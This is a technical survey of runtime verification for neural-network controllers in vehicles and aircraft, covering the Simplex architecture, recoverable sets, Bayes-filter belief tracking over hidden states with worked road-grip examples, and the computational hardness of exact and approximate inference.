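# Runtime verification of a learned controller by approximate Bayesian belief tracking over hidden system states

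## The verifier, the fallback controller and the recoverable set

Runtime verification checks a system's behaviour while the system operates, in addition to any earlier testing and proof. Here the systems are physical machines such as cars, drones and taxiing aircraft. A learned controller, usually a neural network, directs the machine. It learned its behaviour from data and has not been proved safe. A separate program, the runtime verifier, checks each action the learned controller proposes and either allows or blocks it. After a block, a simpler, trusted program called the fallback controller acts instead. The verifier cannot directly observe the true state of the machine and its surroundings, so it uses noisy sensor readings to compute how probable each possible state is. The exact computation can be too slow for a moving machine, so many designs use an approximation.

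### Why check during operation

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, give reasons to doubt that proof or testing can establish before deployment that a learned controller is reliable. Formal analysis had not scaled to networks with millions or billions of parameters, designers cannot foresee every condition on the road, and demonstrating reliability convincingly would take a prohibitive number of tests. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, reach a similar view of newer controllers that contain large general-purpose networks. They add that even a proof about one network does not establish that the whole machine behaves well, because information can get lost or distorted on its way from the sensors through perception and planning to the motors. They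 propose, in a research agenda rather than an experiment, that a learned controller should act only while the conditions that justify its use continue to hold. Those conditions can fail when the vehicle meets even one road surface that the training data lacked.

### The Simplex architecture

Such checks usually use the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts that engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the system ran. It combines a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simple controller with guarantees, and a decision module that chooses between the two. The decision module is another name for the runtime verifier. Musau and colleagues compare the architecture to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

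Lui Sha, one of its originators, explains the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). A designer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been proved correct. The fast program runs first, inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A short check then tests whether the output is in order. If it is not, or if the fast program exceeds its time limit, the slow program sorts the items. The result is correct no matter what program or person does the first sort.

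Controlling a machine is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a given command is correct. Sha observes that it is enough to determine whether the resulting state is still one where the simple controller works. The decision module rejects commands that might lead outside this set of states and accepts the others without checking that they are correct. His example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

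The backup has to be a different kind of component from the one it backs up, because identical copies of a learned component would share its design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as the reason for pairing different algorithms or sensors.

In each control period, typically a fraction of a second, the loop runs as follows:

1. The sensors deliver a reading.
2. The learned controller proposes an action.
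3. The verifier checks where that action could lead.
4. The machine executes the action if the verifier admits it, and the fallback controller's action if not.

The order of computation can add protection. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017), the fallback controller runs at the start of every period and writes its command to the motors' command buffer. The decision module runs last and overwrites that command only if the other controller's proposal passes. If the decision module crashes, the safe command is already in the buffer.

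The check can be quick. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used Simplex to protect a wheeled robot from the errors of a controller that had learned by imitation. Their decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is under a tenth of the control period. The module used an estimate of the robot's state and regions computed in advance, so tracking a probability distribution over states would take additional time.

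Designs differ in how they return control to the unverified controller. In *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020), this happens only when the state is far enough inside the safe region to stay there for several periods, because a looser condition would make the system switch back and forth between controllers. "Safety filter" usually means a design that alters the proposed action as little as safety permits instead of replacing it. Jäger and colleagues object that such filters can switch on and off rapidly near the boundary of the safe set and wear out the motors.

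### Safe now and already lost

A state is admissible if it violates none of the safety conditions. It is recoverable if the fallback controller can take over in that state and keep every later state admissible. The recoverable set, which contains all such states, is smaller than the set of admissible states because physical systems have inertia.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. On a dry road, with a deceleration d of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs v²/2d = 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 20 metres away, the car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything. However, the state is not recoverable, because even with immediate full braking the car would hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second.

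Suppose instead that the obstacle is 30 metres away and the learned controller proposes to hold speed for another half second. The car would cover 10 metres without hitting anything. A verifier that checked only for collisions during that half second would admit the action, and the car would end up in the unrecoverable state just described. The verifier therefore has to test whether the next state is recoverable. Abdi and colleagues describe such a check, which works out what happens if the unverified controller acts for one interval and the fallback controller acts from then on. If the car starts in the recoverable set and every admitted action ends in it, the fallback controller always takes over in time.

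The size of the recoverable set matters almost as much as its correctness. Including unrecoverable states is dangerous, but leaving out recoverable ones makes the verifier intervene too early and wastes the learned controller's abilities. Always using the fallback controller would be trivially safe, but Musau and colleagues mention this design only to dismiss it. In the example, the car would brake to a halt and stay there. Finding a set that is both correct and large takes a lot of computation when the state has many components.

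### Recoverable with a stated probability

The braking example treated the deceleration as certain, but real machines are subject to gusts, bumps and delays. The traditional remedy is a robust controlled invariant set, a set of states in which some control law can keep the system under any disturbance within known bounds. This approach is cautious, and it does not apply when the disturbance is unbounded, as with the Gaussian noise in most statistical models.

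*Computing Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets* (Gao, Johansson and Xie, 2019) replaces the certainty of staying in a set with a probability. A set Q is an N-step probabilistically controlled invariant set at level ε if, from every state in Q, some policy keeps the system inside Q for all of the next N steps with probability at least ε. Designers want ε near one because it is the probability of staying in Q. It applies to all N steps jointly, whereas some earlier definitions bounded the probability at each step separately.

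The test for a given set works backwards from the end. Let V_k(x) be the best achievable probability of staying in Q from step k to step N, starting at x. At the end it equals 1 for every x in Q. Before that, for a system with finitely many states,

V_k(x) = max over actions u of Σ_y T(y | x, u) · V_{k+1}(y), with y ranging over the states in Q,

where T(y | x, u) is the probability that action u leads from x to y. The set qualifies if V_0(x) is at least ε for every x in it. Suppose that the best action keeps the system inside with probability 0.99 from every state. Over ten steps V_0 is then 0.99 to the tenth power, about 0.904, and the set qualifies at level 0.9 but not at 0.95.

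If some states fall short, Gao and colleagues delete them and repeat the calculation on the smaller set, because the good prospects of the remaining states may have depended on passing through the deleted ones. They continue until no more states drop out, and they prove that for finite systems this ends after finitely many rounds.

The definition requires only that a suitable policy exists, so a verifier can rely on it only if the fallback controller actually carries out such a policy. The policy also chooses its action from the current state, so the controller must have access to that state.

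### What the sensors leave hidden

Much of the work on Simplex explicitly makes that assumption. Abdi and colleagues assume that faults do not alter sensor readings, and Mehmood and colleagues assume in their flocking example that each robot accurately senses its neighbours' positions and velocities. In practice, recoverability depends partly on hidden states, which are true conditions that the sensors only partly reveal.

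Road grip is one example of a hidden state. If the road is wet and the car can decelerate at only 4 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second doubles to 50 metres, and a camera may not show the reduced grip. A component fault is another example. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that physical failures can change how a system responds to commands, so a Simplex design made for the healthy system may not work for the damaged one. The intentions of other drivers are also hidden, so in their experiments with model racing cars, Musau and colleagues assumed that an opponent would hold its speed and direction for a short time.

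Learned perception adds another hidden state. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study an aircraft that must use a camera to follow the runway centreline while taxiing. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from each image, and sometimes the estimate is wrong. The verifier then receives the wrong position with no indication of the error.

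The standard mathematical model of such a situation is the hidden Markov model (HMM). *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines an HMM by a finite set of states, the probability of starting in each, the probability of moving from each state to each other one, and the probabilities of the observations each state can produce. The next state depends only on the present one. In a two-state HMM of road grip, for example, the road is dry or wet, it changes rarely, and a reading of high wheel slip is more likely when it is wet.

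A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds actions to an HMM, so the probabilities of moving between states depend on what the controller does. An HMM's transition probabilities already include the effects of the controller's usual behavior, so a verifier can use them to compute the risk of continuing as usual. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025), for instance, assigns a risk to each state of an HMM and does not include actions. The verifier needs a POMDP to compare one proposed action with another.

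Given either model, the history of observations (and, in a POMDP, of actions) determines a belief, which assigns to each state s the probability b(s) that it is the true state. The Bayes filter keeps this belief up to date. *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Torfah and Seshia, 2021) uses a running example to show why the whole history matters, in which an aircraft on its final approach tracks a maintenance vehicle that may cross the runway. Any one report of the vehicle's position could be wrong, but the aircraft receives a sequence of reports, which become more accurate as it gets closer.

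### The admission rule

With R for the recoverable set, the exit probability of a proposed action a is

exit(a) = Σ_s b(s) · Pr(next state is outside R | s, a).

For each possible state, the verifier multiplies the probability of that state by the probability that action a would take the system from that state out of the recoverable set. The sum of these products is exit(a). The verifier admits the action if exit(a) is at most the risk threshold, which the designer chooses.

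Suppose the car is again travelling at 20 metres per second, with the obstacle now 55 metres ahead, and the belief assigns probability 0.9 to a dry road and 0.1 to a wet one. The learned controller proposes to hold speed for half a second, which would leave 45 metres. The car needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road but 50 on a wet one, so the action would take it outside the recoverable set only if the road is wet. The exit probability is therefore 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. At a risk threshold of 0.05, the verifier blocks the action and the fallback controller brakes, which stops the car 5 metres short of the obstacle even on a wet road. If earlier readings had lowered the probability of a wet road to 0.02, the verifier would have allowed the same action.

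Two simpler rules show why the weights matter. If the verifier assumed the most probable state was the true one, it would treat the road as dry and admit the action in both cases. If it instead blocked every action that is unsafe in any possible state, it would stop the car in both cases and keep doing so until the readings ruled out a wet road. Scarbro and Mangal tested a published method of this second kind and concluded that it can be too conservative to give a usable verifier.

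Their own rule uses two thresholds. For each true state, they list the actions that keep the system in a certified safe set with probability at least γ. They admit an action if the states for which it is listed have a combined probability of at least β. An admitted action therefore leaves the set with probability at most 1 − βγ, which is just under 0.1 when both thresholds are 0.95. In the variant by Junges and colleagues, each state has a risk, such as the probability of a crash within a set number of steps, and the verifier compares the weighted sum of these risks with a threshold. Skurka and colleagues note that, if the model is right, this weighted sum has the smallest mean squared error of any estimate of the risk based on the observations.

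The rule limits the risk of one action at a time, and a run may contain thousands. It also takes b as given. The methods for supplying b, or for doing without it, differ over how much an approximation may distort the verdicts and how far anyone should trust the model behind them:

- Exact filtering computes the belief itself, in a finite model whose probabilities are all known.
- Particle filters represent the belief by a collection of weighted sample states, and accept sampling error in return for handling systems that defeat the exact calculation.
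- Parametric methods confine the belief to a family of distributions that a few numbers describe, such as the bell-shaped Gaussians, which keeps each update cheap.
- Set-based methods, including that of Scarbro and Mangal, track a belief envelope, a set of beliefs guaranteed to contain the true one when the model's probabilities are certain only within bounds, and admit an action only if it passes under every belief in the set.
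- Learned monitors estimate the risk from the observations with a classifier or network trained on past runs, and so avoid the need for an explicit model, although in the experiments of Skurka and colleagues they did worse than model-based monitors built from the same amount of data.

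## Exact belief tracking in a known finite model

When the model is finite and all its probabilities are correct, the verifier can compute the belief exactly by repeating simple arithmetic at every step. The belief then contains all the information from past readings and actions about the present state.

### What the belief retains

A verifier could store the entire history of actions and observations, but the history grows at every step. As *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains, the belief summarises this history without losing anything that matters for choosing actions. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), which cites a 1965 paper by Åström for the idea, gives the formal condition. A summary I_t of the history h_t is sufficient if, at every step t,

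P(s_t | I_t) = P(s_t | h_t),

and if the new summary follows from the old one, the last action and the latest observation. The belief meets the first condition by definition, and the Bayes filter below shows that it meets the second. It also stays the same size however long the run lasts, an advantage that *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) emphasises. A model with n states needs n probabilities.

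A short calculation shows why the exit probability has the smallest mean squared error, as Skurka and colleagues noted. Let r(s) be the probability that the proposed action leaves the recoverable set from state s, and let c be any estimate of r(s) that the verifier might make after history h. The mean squared error of c is

E[(r(s) − c)² | h] = Var(r(s) | h) + (E[r(s) | h] − c)².

The first term is the uncertainty that remains after all the readings, and no choice of c changes it. The second term is zero only if c equals the exit probability, which is the average of r(s) under the belief.

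The average is also the right quantity to compare with a threshold. Suppose that blocking an action incurs a loss of 1 and leaving the recoverable set incurs a loss of 20. Admitting the action then has an expected loss of 20 × exit(a), which is less than 1 when the exit probability is below 0.05. A designer with these losses would therefore set the risk threshold at 0.05.

### The Bayes filter

Let b be the belief before a step, a the action taken and o the reading that follows. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a state s′ is proportional to the probability of o in s′, given the history, times the probability that s′ had before the reading arrived. The model simplifies both factors. The reading depends only on the present state, so the first factor is a fixed number O(o | s′). The present state depends only on the previous state and the action, so the second factor is a sum over previous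 states. This gives three operations:

1. Predict: b⁻(s′) = Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) · b(s).
2. Weight by the likelihood of the reading: w(s′) = O(o | s′) · b⁻(s′).
3. Normalise, so that the probabilities add up to one: b′(s′) = w(s′) / Σ_x w(x).

*Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) notes that HMM researchers call this procedure the forward algorithm. The divisor in the third operation is the model's predicted probability of the reading. If it is zero, the reading is impossible under the model and the filter cannot compute an updated belief, so the designer must decide in advance what the verifier does then.

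With n states, the prediction takes about n² multiplications and the other two operations take about n each. Memory grows only in proportion to n. If most transitions are impossible, the program can skip them, and the amount of computation then depends on the number of possible transitions. The difficulty is that each additional hidden condition multiplies the number of states.

Junges and colleagues point out that with exact arithmetic, the fractions in the belief can need more digits as the history gets longer. They suggest using fixed-precision numbers instead and always rounding the probabilities up. The rounding error grows over time, but it can only make the verifier too cautious.

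No other update rule can avoid these computational requirements and still give the exact belief. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) proves that any rule which computes the new posterior from the old one, the action and the observation must agree with the Bayes filter on every belief that can arise. This is because each such belief comes from some history, and extending that history with the new action and observation gives a history with only one posterior. A program may organise the arithmetic more cleverly, but if its results differ from the filter's, they are approximations.

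### A road that may be icy

Suppose a road is either good or icy, and the initial probability of ice is 0.05. At each step, a good road turns icy with probability 0.05 and an icy road turns good with probability 0.1. A slip alarm sounds with probability 0.8 on ice and 0.1 on a good road. The learned controller proposes to keep the car's speed, which would take the car out of the recoverable set with probability 0.2 on ice and 0.001 on a good road. The risk threshold is 0.05.

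The prediction for the first step is

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0925

for ice, and therefore 0.9075 for good road. Suppose the alarm now sounds. The weights are 0.0925 × 0.8 = 0.0740 for ice and 0.9075 × 0.1 = 0.0908 for good road. Dividing the first by their sum gives a probability of ice of 0.449. The exit probability is

0.449 × 0.2 + 0.551 × 0.001 = 0.090,

and the verifier blocks the action.

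If the alarm stays silent, the weights are 0.0925 × 0.2 = 0.0185 and 0.9075 × 0.9 = 0.8168. The probability of ice falls to 0.022 and the exit probability is 0.005, so the verifier allows the action.

The table adds two histories in which a second reading follows the first alarm. Its last column gives the verdict of a verifier that treats the most likely state as certain.

| Readings so far | Probability of ice | Exit probability | Verdict under the belief | Verdict under the most likely state |
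|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0.449 | 0.090 | Block | Admit |
| Silence | 0.022 | 0.005 | Admit | Admit |
| Alarm, silence | 0.144 | 0.030 | Admit | Admit |
| Alarm, alarm | 0.859 | 0.172 | Block | Block |

The earlier alarm still raises the probability of ice after a silent step. Two silent steps in a row would leave that probability at 0.016, about a ninth of its value after an alarm followed by a silent step.

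A silent alarm is also different from a missing reading. Silence is evidence of good road, because a working alarm usually sounds on ice. If the sensor delivers no reading, the filter can only predict, and the probability of ice rises towards one third, the long-run fraction of time that the road is icy. If p is the probability of ice, the exit probability is 0.001 + 0.199p, which exceeds the threshold when p is above 0.246. If no readings arrive from the start, this happens at the eighth step, and the verifier blocks the action even though the alarm has never sounded.

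### Why the most likely state is not enough

After the first alarm, good road is still more likely than ice, so a verifier that used only the most likely state would calculate an exit probability of 0.001, 1/90 of the correct value. It would wrongly admit the action whenever the probability of ice is between 0.246 and 0.5.

In this example the simpler verifier corrects itself after a second alarm, but only because it still computes the whole belief and ignores part of it when it reaches a verdict. It would do much worse if it saved memory by keeping only the most likely state from one step to the next. After the first alarm it would record the road as certainly good. The next prediction would give ice a probability of 0.05, and a second alarm would raise this only to 0.296, so the verifier would again record the road as certainly good. This would repeat after every further alarm, and the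 verifier would never detect the ice. The exact belief would give ice a probability of about 0.98 after ten alarms in a row.

### A joint belief over machine and requirement

Runtime verification originally dealt with software whose relevant events a monitor could observe directly. *Runtime Verification of Stochastic, Faulty Systems* (Wilcox and Williams, 2010) applied Bayesian filtering to machines with hidden states and parts that wear out. Wilcox's master's thesis, *Runtime Verification for Stochastic Systems* (2010), gives a fuller account. Wilcox knew of no earlier monitor for requirements about hidden states. Sistla and Srinivas had monitored hidden Markov models in 2008, but their requirements were about the observations.

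Her example is a system that steers a car back when it drifts out of its lane. One requirement is that the system never receives control of the car after an actuator, such as the steering motor, has failed. The monitor cannot see a failure directly. If the system commands a turn and the wheel sensor reports no movement, either the motor or the sensor could be broken.

Whether the car has met this requirement depends on the order of past events. Wilcox therefore translates the requirement into an automaton, a small machine whose state records what has happened so far. The automaton has three states: no failure yet, a failure without any later grant of control, and a violation. Once it enters the violation state, it stays there. The probability that the car has met the requirement is the total probability of the other two states.

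The car and the automaton depend on each other, so keeping a separate belief about each can give wrong probabilities. Suppose that failures are permanent and that the motor has failed with probability 0.5. The automaton has then recorded a failure with probability 0.5, always in the same cases. Multiplying two separate beliefs would give probability 0.25 to a working motor whose failure the automaton has recorded, which is impossible. Listing every possible sequence of past states would avoid this mistake, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with time. Wilcox's program for that method ran out of memory after nine observations.

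She solves this by treating each pair of a car state and an automaton state as one state of a larger HMM and running the ordinary Bayes filter on the pairs. On a model of one actuator with two normal and two failed modes, the program processed 200,000 observations in 7.2 seconds on a laptop-class processor of the time, or 36 microseconds each. It gave normal runs a probability above 99.99 percent of having met the requirement, and it detected the violation in every faulty run without delay.

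These results show that the method works and is fast on a small model, but the accuracy test was easy. In each faulty run, every explanation consistent with the observations included a failure, so the monitor never had to compare a likely harmless explanation with an unlikely dangerous one, as in the road example. Wilcox left larger models to future work and expected systems with millions of states to need an approximate update.

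Her monitor also reports on what has already happened. To check a proposed action, a verifier would run the prediction step once more under that action and read off the probability of the violation state.

### Filling the gaps in a program's trace

*Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues, 2011) uses the same pairing for a different purpose, which is to handle gaps in the record of a program's events. Monitoring every event slows a program down, so some monitors skip events. A record with gaps may look correct only because the monitor missed the violation.

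Their method first learns an HMM of the program from complete records. It then tracks a joint belief over the HMM's state and the state of an automaton for the requirement. While the record is complete, the observed events determine the automaton's state. At a gap, the algorithm advances the automaton on each event that could have occurred and weights the result by the event's probability under the HMM. If the gap's length is uncertain, it also averages over the possible lengths. Each gap is thus handled by the prediction step without a reading, as with the failed slip sensor, except that the unseen events also change the automaton's state.

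The researchers tested the method on a simulated Mars rover. The requirement was that every command must eventually succeed, with no failure reported before it does. The simulator produced 200 traces (records of events) with 200 commands each, and about half of them violated the requirement. The researchers learned the probabilities of a six-state hidden Markov model (HMM) from half of the traces and evaluated the method on the rest, with 47 percent of the events replaced by gaps.

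To measure accuracy, they grouped the traces by their computed probability of meeting the requirement and compared this probability with the share of each group that actually met it. The average difference was 0.0205. Checking the incomplete traces as if nothing were missing raised the difference to 0.3135, about 15 times as much.

This measure tests whether the probabilities are right on average, but not whether they separate good traces from bad ones. A monitor that gave every trace the overall share of good traces as its probability would also score close to zero. The experiment also favoured the monitor because the researchers used the original traces to work out which command each missing event belonged to. They acknowledge that a real monitor could not do this perfectly.

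The paper defines overhead as the extra running time divided by the program's normal running time, but it gives no overhead for the estimator. *Adaptive Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2012) explains that the earlier calculations were done after the runs ended, and that doing them live would cause very high overhead. With a fixed time budget, a slow estimator undermines its own purpose, because the monitor has to skip more events to make time for it.

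To solve this, they compute the beliefs in advance and store them in a graph. Each observation then leads from one stored belief to the next, and this step takes the same short time whatever the size of the model. Since the number of possible beliefs may be infinite, the program merges those whose probabilities differ by at most ε in total. With ε at 0.1, an HMM with only three states needed between 11,622 and 33,234 stored beliefs.

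Bartocci and colleagues argue that each merger adds at most ε to the error and that later updates never enlarge it. The second claim relies on an informal argument that normalising cannot increase the difference between two beliefs, but the road example shows that it can. Beliefs that give ice a probability of 0.05 and 0 differ by 0.1 in total, so the program could merge them. After one alarm, the probabilities of ice become 0.449 and 0.296, and the total difference rises to 0.306.

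The researchers tested the method on a Linux kernel file system, checking for threads that accessed protected data without holding the required lock. In runs without any such violation, fewer than 50 monitors on average ended with an error probability above 0.8 when the system observed 50 or 75 percent of function calls. At 85 percent, the number rose to about 5,500, and the researchers had not yet explained the increase. With a correct model and exact filtering, at least 80 percent of the monitors above 0.8 should have corresponded to real violations, but these runs had none. The learned probabilities, the merged beliefs or the implementation must have been at fault, but the results do not show which.

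## Why exact tracking becomes intractable

Wilcox's monitor was fast because its model had very few states. Exact verification of a larger system can fail if there are too many states, if a belief over continuous quantities has no finite description, if some behaviour has no known probabilities, or if the recoverable set takes too long to compute.

### Too many states

Suppose a drone has 30 parts, each of which either works or has failed. A state lists the condition of every part, so there are 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. A belief holds one probability per state, which takes 8.6 gigabytes at eight bytes per probability, and one prediction step can take about 10¹⁸ multiplications. Each additional part doubles the storage and quadruples the multiplications. *Exploiting Causality for Selective Belief Filtering in Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2014) notes that, in general, the storage and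 update time of an exact belief grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

The model can be small. If the next condition of each part depends on the present condition of only three parts, 30 tables of eight probabilities describe all the transitions. Researchers call a model in this form a dynamic Bayesian network. The belief could also be small if the parts stayed independent, because 30 failure probabilities would be enough to describe it.

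A single reading can make independent failures dependent. Suppose two parts have each failed with probability 0.1, independently, and a warning light comes on whenever at least one has failed. The light comes on with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Once it is on, each part has failed with probability 0.1/0.19 = 0.526, and both have failed with probability 0.01/0.19 = 0.053. A verifier that stored only the two separate probabilities would multiply them and get 0.277 for a double failure, about five times the correct value. If the proposed action would take the system out of the recoverable set only when both parts have failed, a verifier with a risk threshold of 0.1 would block the action, even though the exact risk of 0.053 is below the threshold.

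Parts that influence each other also become correlated without any sensor reading. Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, give an example in which all variables start out independent and only a few influence each other directly. By the third time step every variable depends on every other, and with a sensor reading this takes only two steps. They conclude that the exact belief has no compact form unless the system consists of completely separate subsystems. *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs* (2013) likewise describes correlations spreading through the network until most or all variables depend on each other.

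### What the hardness results prove

Results about Bayesian networks show that no algorithm is likely to track beliefs exactly in every model without listing all the states. A Bayesian network describes the joint distribution of many variables with a graph and a table for each variable. Each table gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. Inference means computing the probabilities of some variables given the observed values of others, so updating a belief over many variables is a case of inference.

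Cooper (1990) proved in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. If an algorithm could perform it in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, then every problem whose solutions a computer can check that quickly could also be solved that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the result holds because a network can represent any logical formula.

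Computing a probability exactly can be at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution, and nobody knows a fast way to do that for every formula. For example, suppose A and B are each true with probability 0.5, independently, and a variable F is true exactly when the formula "A or B, but not both" holds. The formula holds in two of the four equally likely cases, so F is true with probability 0.5. For any formula set up this way, the probability of F is zero only when the formula has no solution, so computing that probability shows whether a solution exists.

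Approximating the probability is also hard. An estimate that is correct to within some factor must be zero when the true probability is zero and positive otherwise, so it also settles whether the formula has a solution. Dagum and Luby (1993), in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard*, proved that approximation is NP-hard for this kind of error and for absolute error, the difference between the estimate and the true probability. According to the textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, this applies to any guaranteed absolute error below 0.5. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 0.5, so even a slightly better guarantee is NP-hard to achieve for networks in general. Huggins adds that the same limit applies to randomised algorithms, under a widely accepted assumption in complexity theory.

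These results are consistent with the Bayes filter's modest running time. The filter runs in time polynomial in the number of states, whereas Cooper measured the size of the problem by the network's tables, which can be far smaller than the number of states. The results also concern the worst case. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (2022) explains that Cooper's proof allows any network and any choice of observed variables, and that exact algorithms take less than exponential time on certain classes of network. A designer needs only one model to be tractable, and can choose it with tractability in mind.

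Near-certain relationships between variables cause much of the difficulty. Huggins describes a later, fast randomised algorithm with a guaranteed relative error, from Dagum and Luby's *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* (1997). The algorithm requires that no variable's probabilities change by too large a factor when the variables that influence it change. Many verifiers would not meet this condition. In Wilcox's joint model, for example, the automaton for the requirement moves with probability 0 or 1.

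The hardness results therefore also apply to the approximate methods in the following sections. Unless the accepted assumptions of complexity theory are wrong, no method can be both fast and accurate on every model, so any accuracy guarantee for a fast method has to rely on some property of the particular model.

### Continuous states without a finite description

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a belief about them is a probability density instead of a list of numbers. If the motion and the sensors are linear and all the noise is Gaussian, a Gaussian belief stays Gaussian after every update, so the Kalman filter can represent it exactly by tracking only its mean and covariance.

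This case is exceptional. *A Guided Tour of the Equations of Nonlinear Filtering for Diffusion Processes* (2026) explains that nonlinear systems in general have no exact filter that can be described by finitely many numbers, although a few do, the best-known example being the Beneš filter.

The standard counterexample is the cubic sensor. A quantity x wanders at random, and a sensor reports x³ plus noise. *Universal Nonlinear Filtering Using Feynman Path Integrals II* (2007) describes it as one of the simplest problems without a finite-dimensional filter. The reason is easiest to see in a version with separate time steps. A reading y multiplies the belief by a factor proportional to

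exp(−(y − x³)² / 2σ²),

where σ is the size of the sensor noise. The exponent contains terms in x³ and x⁶. If the belief already has this form, multiplying by the factor only changes the coefficients, and two numbers are enough. But x then wanders before the next reading, which smears the density into a shape outside the family. The next reading and the next smearing change the shape again. With a linear sensor, both operations turn one Gaussian into another.

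*A finite dimensional filter with exponential conditional density* (2009) presents a specially constructed system that avoids this problem. It keeps the cubic sensor but adds a force on x that exactly cancels the smearing. The density at time t is then proportional to exp(Y·x³ − (1 + t/2)·x⁶), where Y is the accumulated sensor signal, so Y and t describe it completely. However, the force has to depend on Y, and real machines do not normally have dynamics of this kind.

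Exact tracking can also become intractable in systems that switch between modes. Suppose a car has linear dynamics that differ on dry and wet road, and the road can change at every step. For each possible sequence of road conditions, the belief about the car is Gaussian, so the whole belief is a weighted mixture with one Gaussian per sequence. The number of sequences doubles at each step, so at ten steps per second an exact mixture would have more than a billion components after three seconds. Boyen and Koller mention this exponential growth as a reason for limiting the number of components.

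A verifier needs only an exit probability accurate enough to compare with the threshold, not the exact density. *Stochastic filtering via L2 projection on mixture manifolds* (2013) reports that an approximation with a fixed number of parameters worked very well on the cubic sensor in earlier studies. The paper itself uses a different approximation, which sometimes failed abruptly on sensors of this type.

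### Choices without known probabilities

A driver at a crossing may wait or go, and a designer may have no data on how likely each choice is. Suppose a vehicle stands beside a runway and, if its driver decides to go, reaches the runway in the next step with probability 0.9. The probability that it is on the runway after that step is 0 if the driver waits and 0.9 if the driver goes. The Bayes filter cannot continue without a probability for the decision, so a cautious verifier has to consider both beliefs and use the worse one.

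Junges and colleagues analyse models that combine such open choices with ordinary probabilities. A scheduler is a rule that settles every open choice. Under any one scheduler, the readings determine a single belief and therefore a single weighted risk. The verifier must compute the highest risk that any scheduler can produce, including schedulers that use the true state and the whole history. It can track the set of possible states if the model has only open choices, or a single belief if the model has only probabilities. If the model has both, the verifier must track a set of beliefs.

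The set can be infinite, because a scheduler may also choose at random, but the verifier only needs its extreme points, the beliefs that are not weighted averages of other beliefs in the set. The risk of an average lies between the risks of the beliefs that make it up, so the highest risk occurs at an extreme point. The number of extreme points is finite but can be very large. If a belief covers ten possible states with two choices in each, a single update can produce up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 new beliefs.

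Junges and colleagues prove that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. Their construction has a starting state and n pairs of states, for a total of 2n + 1. The system enters each pair with probability 1/n, and a nondeterministic choice then selects the pair's "high" or "low" state. The readings are the same in every case. Each resulting belief assigns probability 1/n to one state in every pair and zero to the other. With three pairs there are eight such beliefs, all of them extreme points. With 30 pairs, a model of only 61 states produces more than a billion.

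The verifier cannot safely discard beliefs that currently look harmless, because in an extended version of the construction, later readings can make any belief the riskiest. With three pairs, some continuation makes the true risk 1 while every other belief gives at most 2/3, so a verifier that had dropped the riskiest belief would underestimate the risk. The loss from one missing belief is only 1/n in this construction, so the theorem does not show that the error is large.

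Discarding small probabilities within a belief can do much more damage. For example, a program might round a motor's failure probability of 0.001 to zero, then receive a reading that only a failed motor can produce. The correct probability of failure is now 1, but the reading is impossible under the rounded belief, and under the convention that Junges and colleagues use, the computed risk is zero. They conclude that the error has no upper bound, because their risk measure can be any non-negative quantity, such as an expected cost. If the risk is an exit probability, the error is at most 1, and it could reach 1 here. The same problem can occur with a single belief in an ordinary HMM. Rounding up instead of down avoids it.

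### Unrolling the model along the readings

Junges and colleagues also found an algorithm that avoids tracking beliefs altogether. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the number of readings. It works as follows:

1. Split the states so that each one produces exactly one reading.
2. Make a copy of the model for every time step so far, with transitions leading from each copy to the next.
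3. From each state in the last copy, add a transition to a "danger" state with a probability equal to that state's risk, and otherwise to a "safe" state. (The algorithm first rescales risks to lie between 0 and 1.)
4. Wherever a state's reading differs from the actual reading at that time, send the path back to the start.
5. Compute the highest probability, over all schedulers, of eventually reaching the danger state.

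Sending paths back to the start has the same effect as conditioning on the readings. Suppose that, under some scheduler, a run matches the readings with probability 0.2, and that it matches them and also reaches danger with probability 0.05. The other 0.8 starts again. The probability p of eventually reaching danger therefore satisfies

p = 0.05 + 0.8p,

which gives p = 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the same result, 0.05/0.2.

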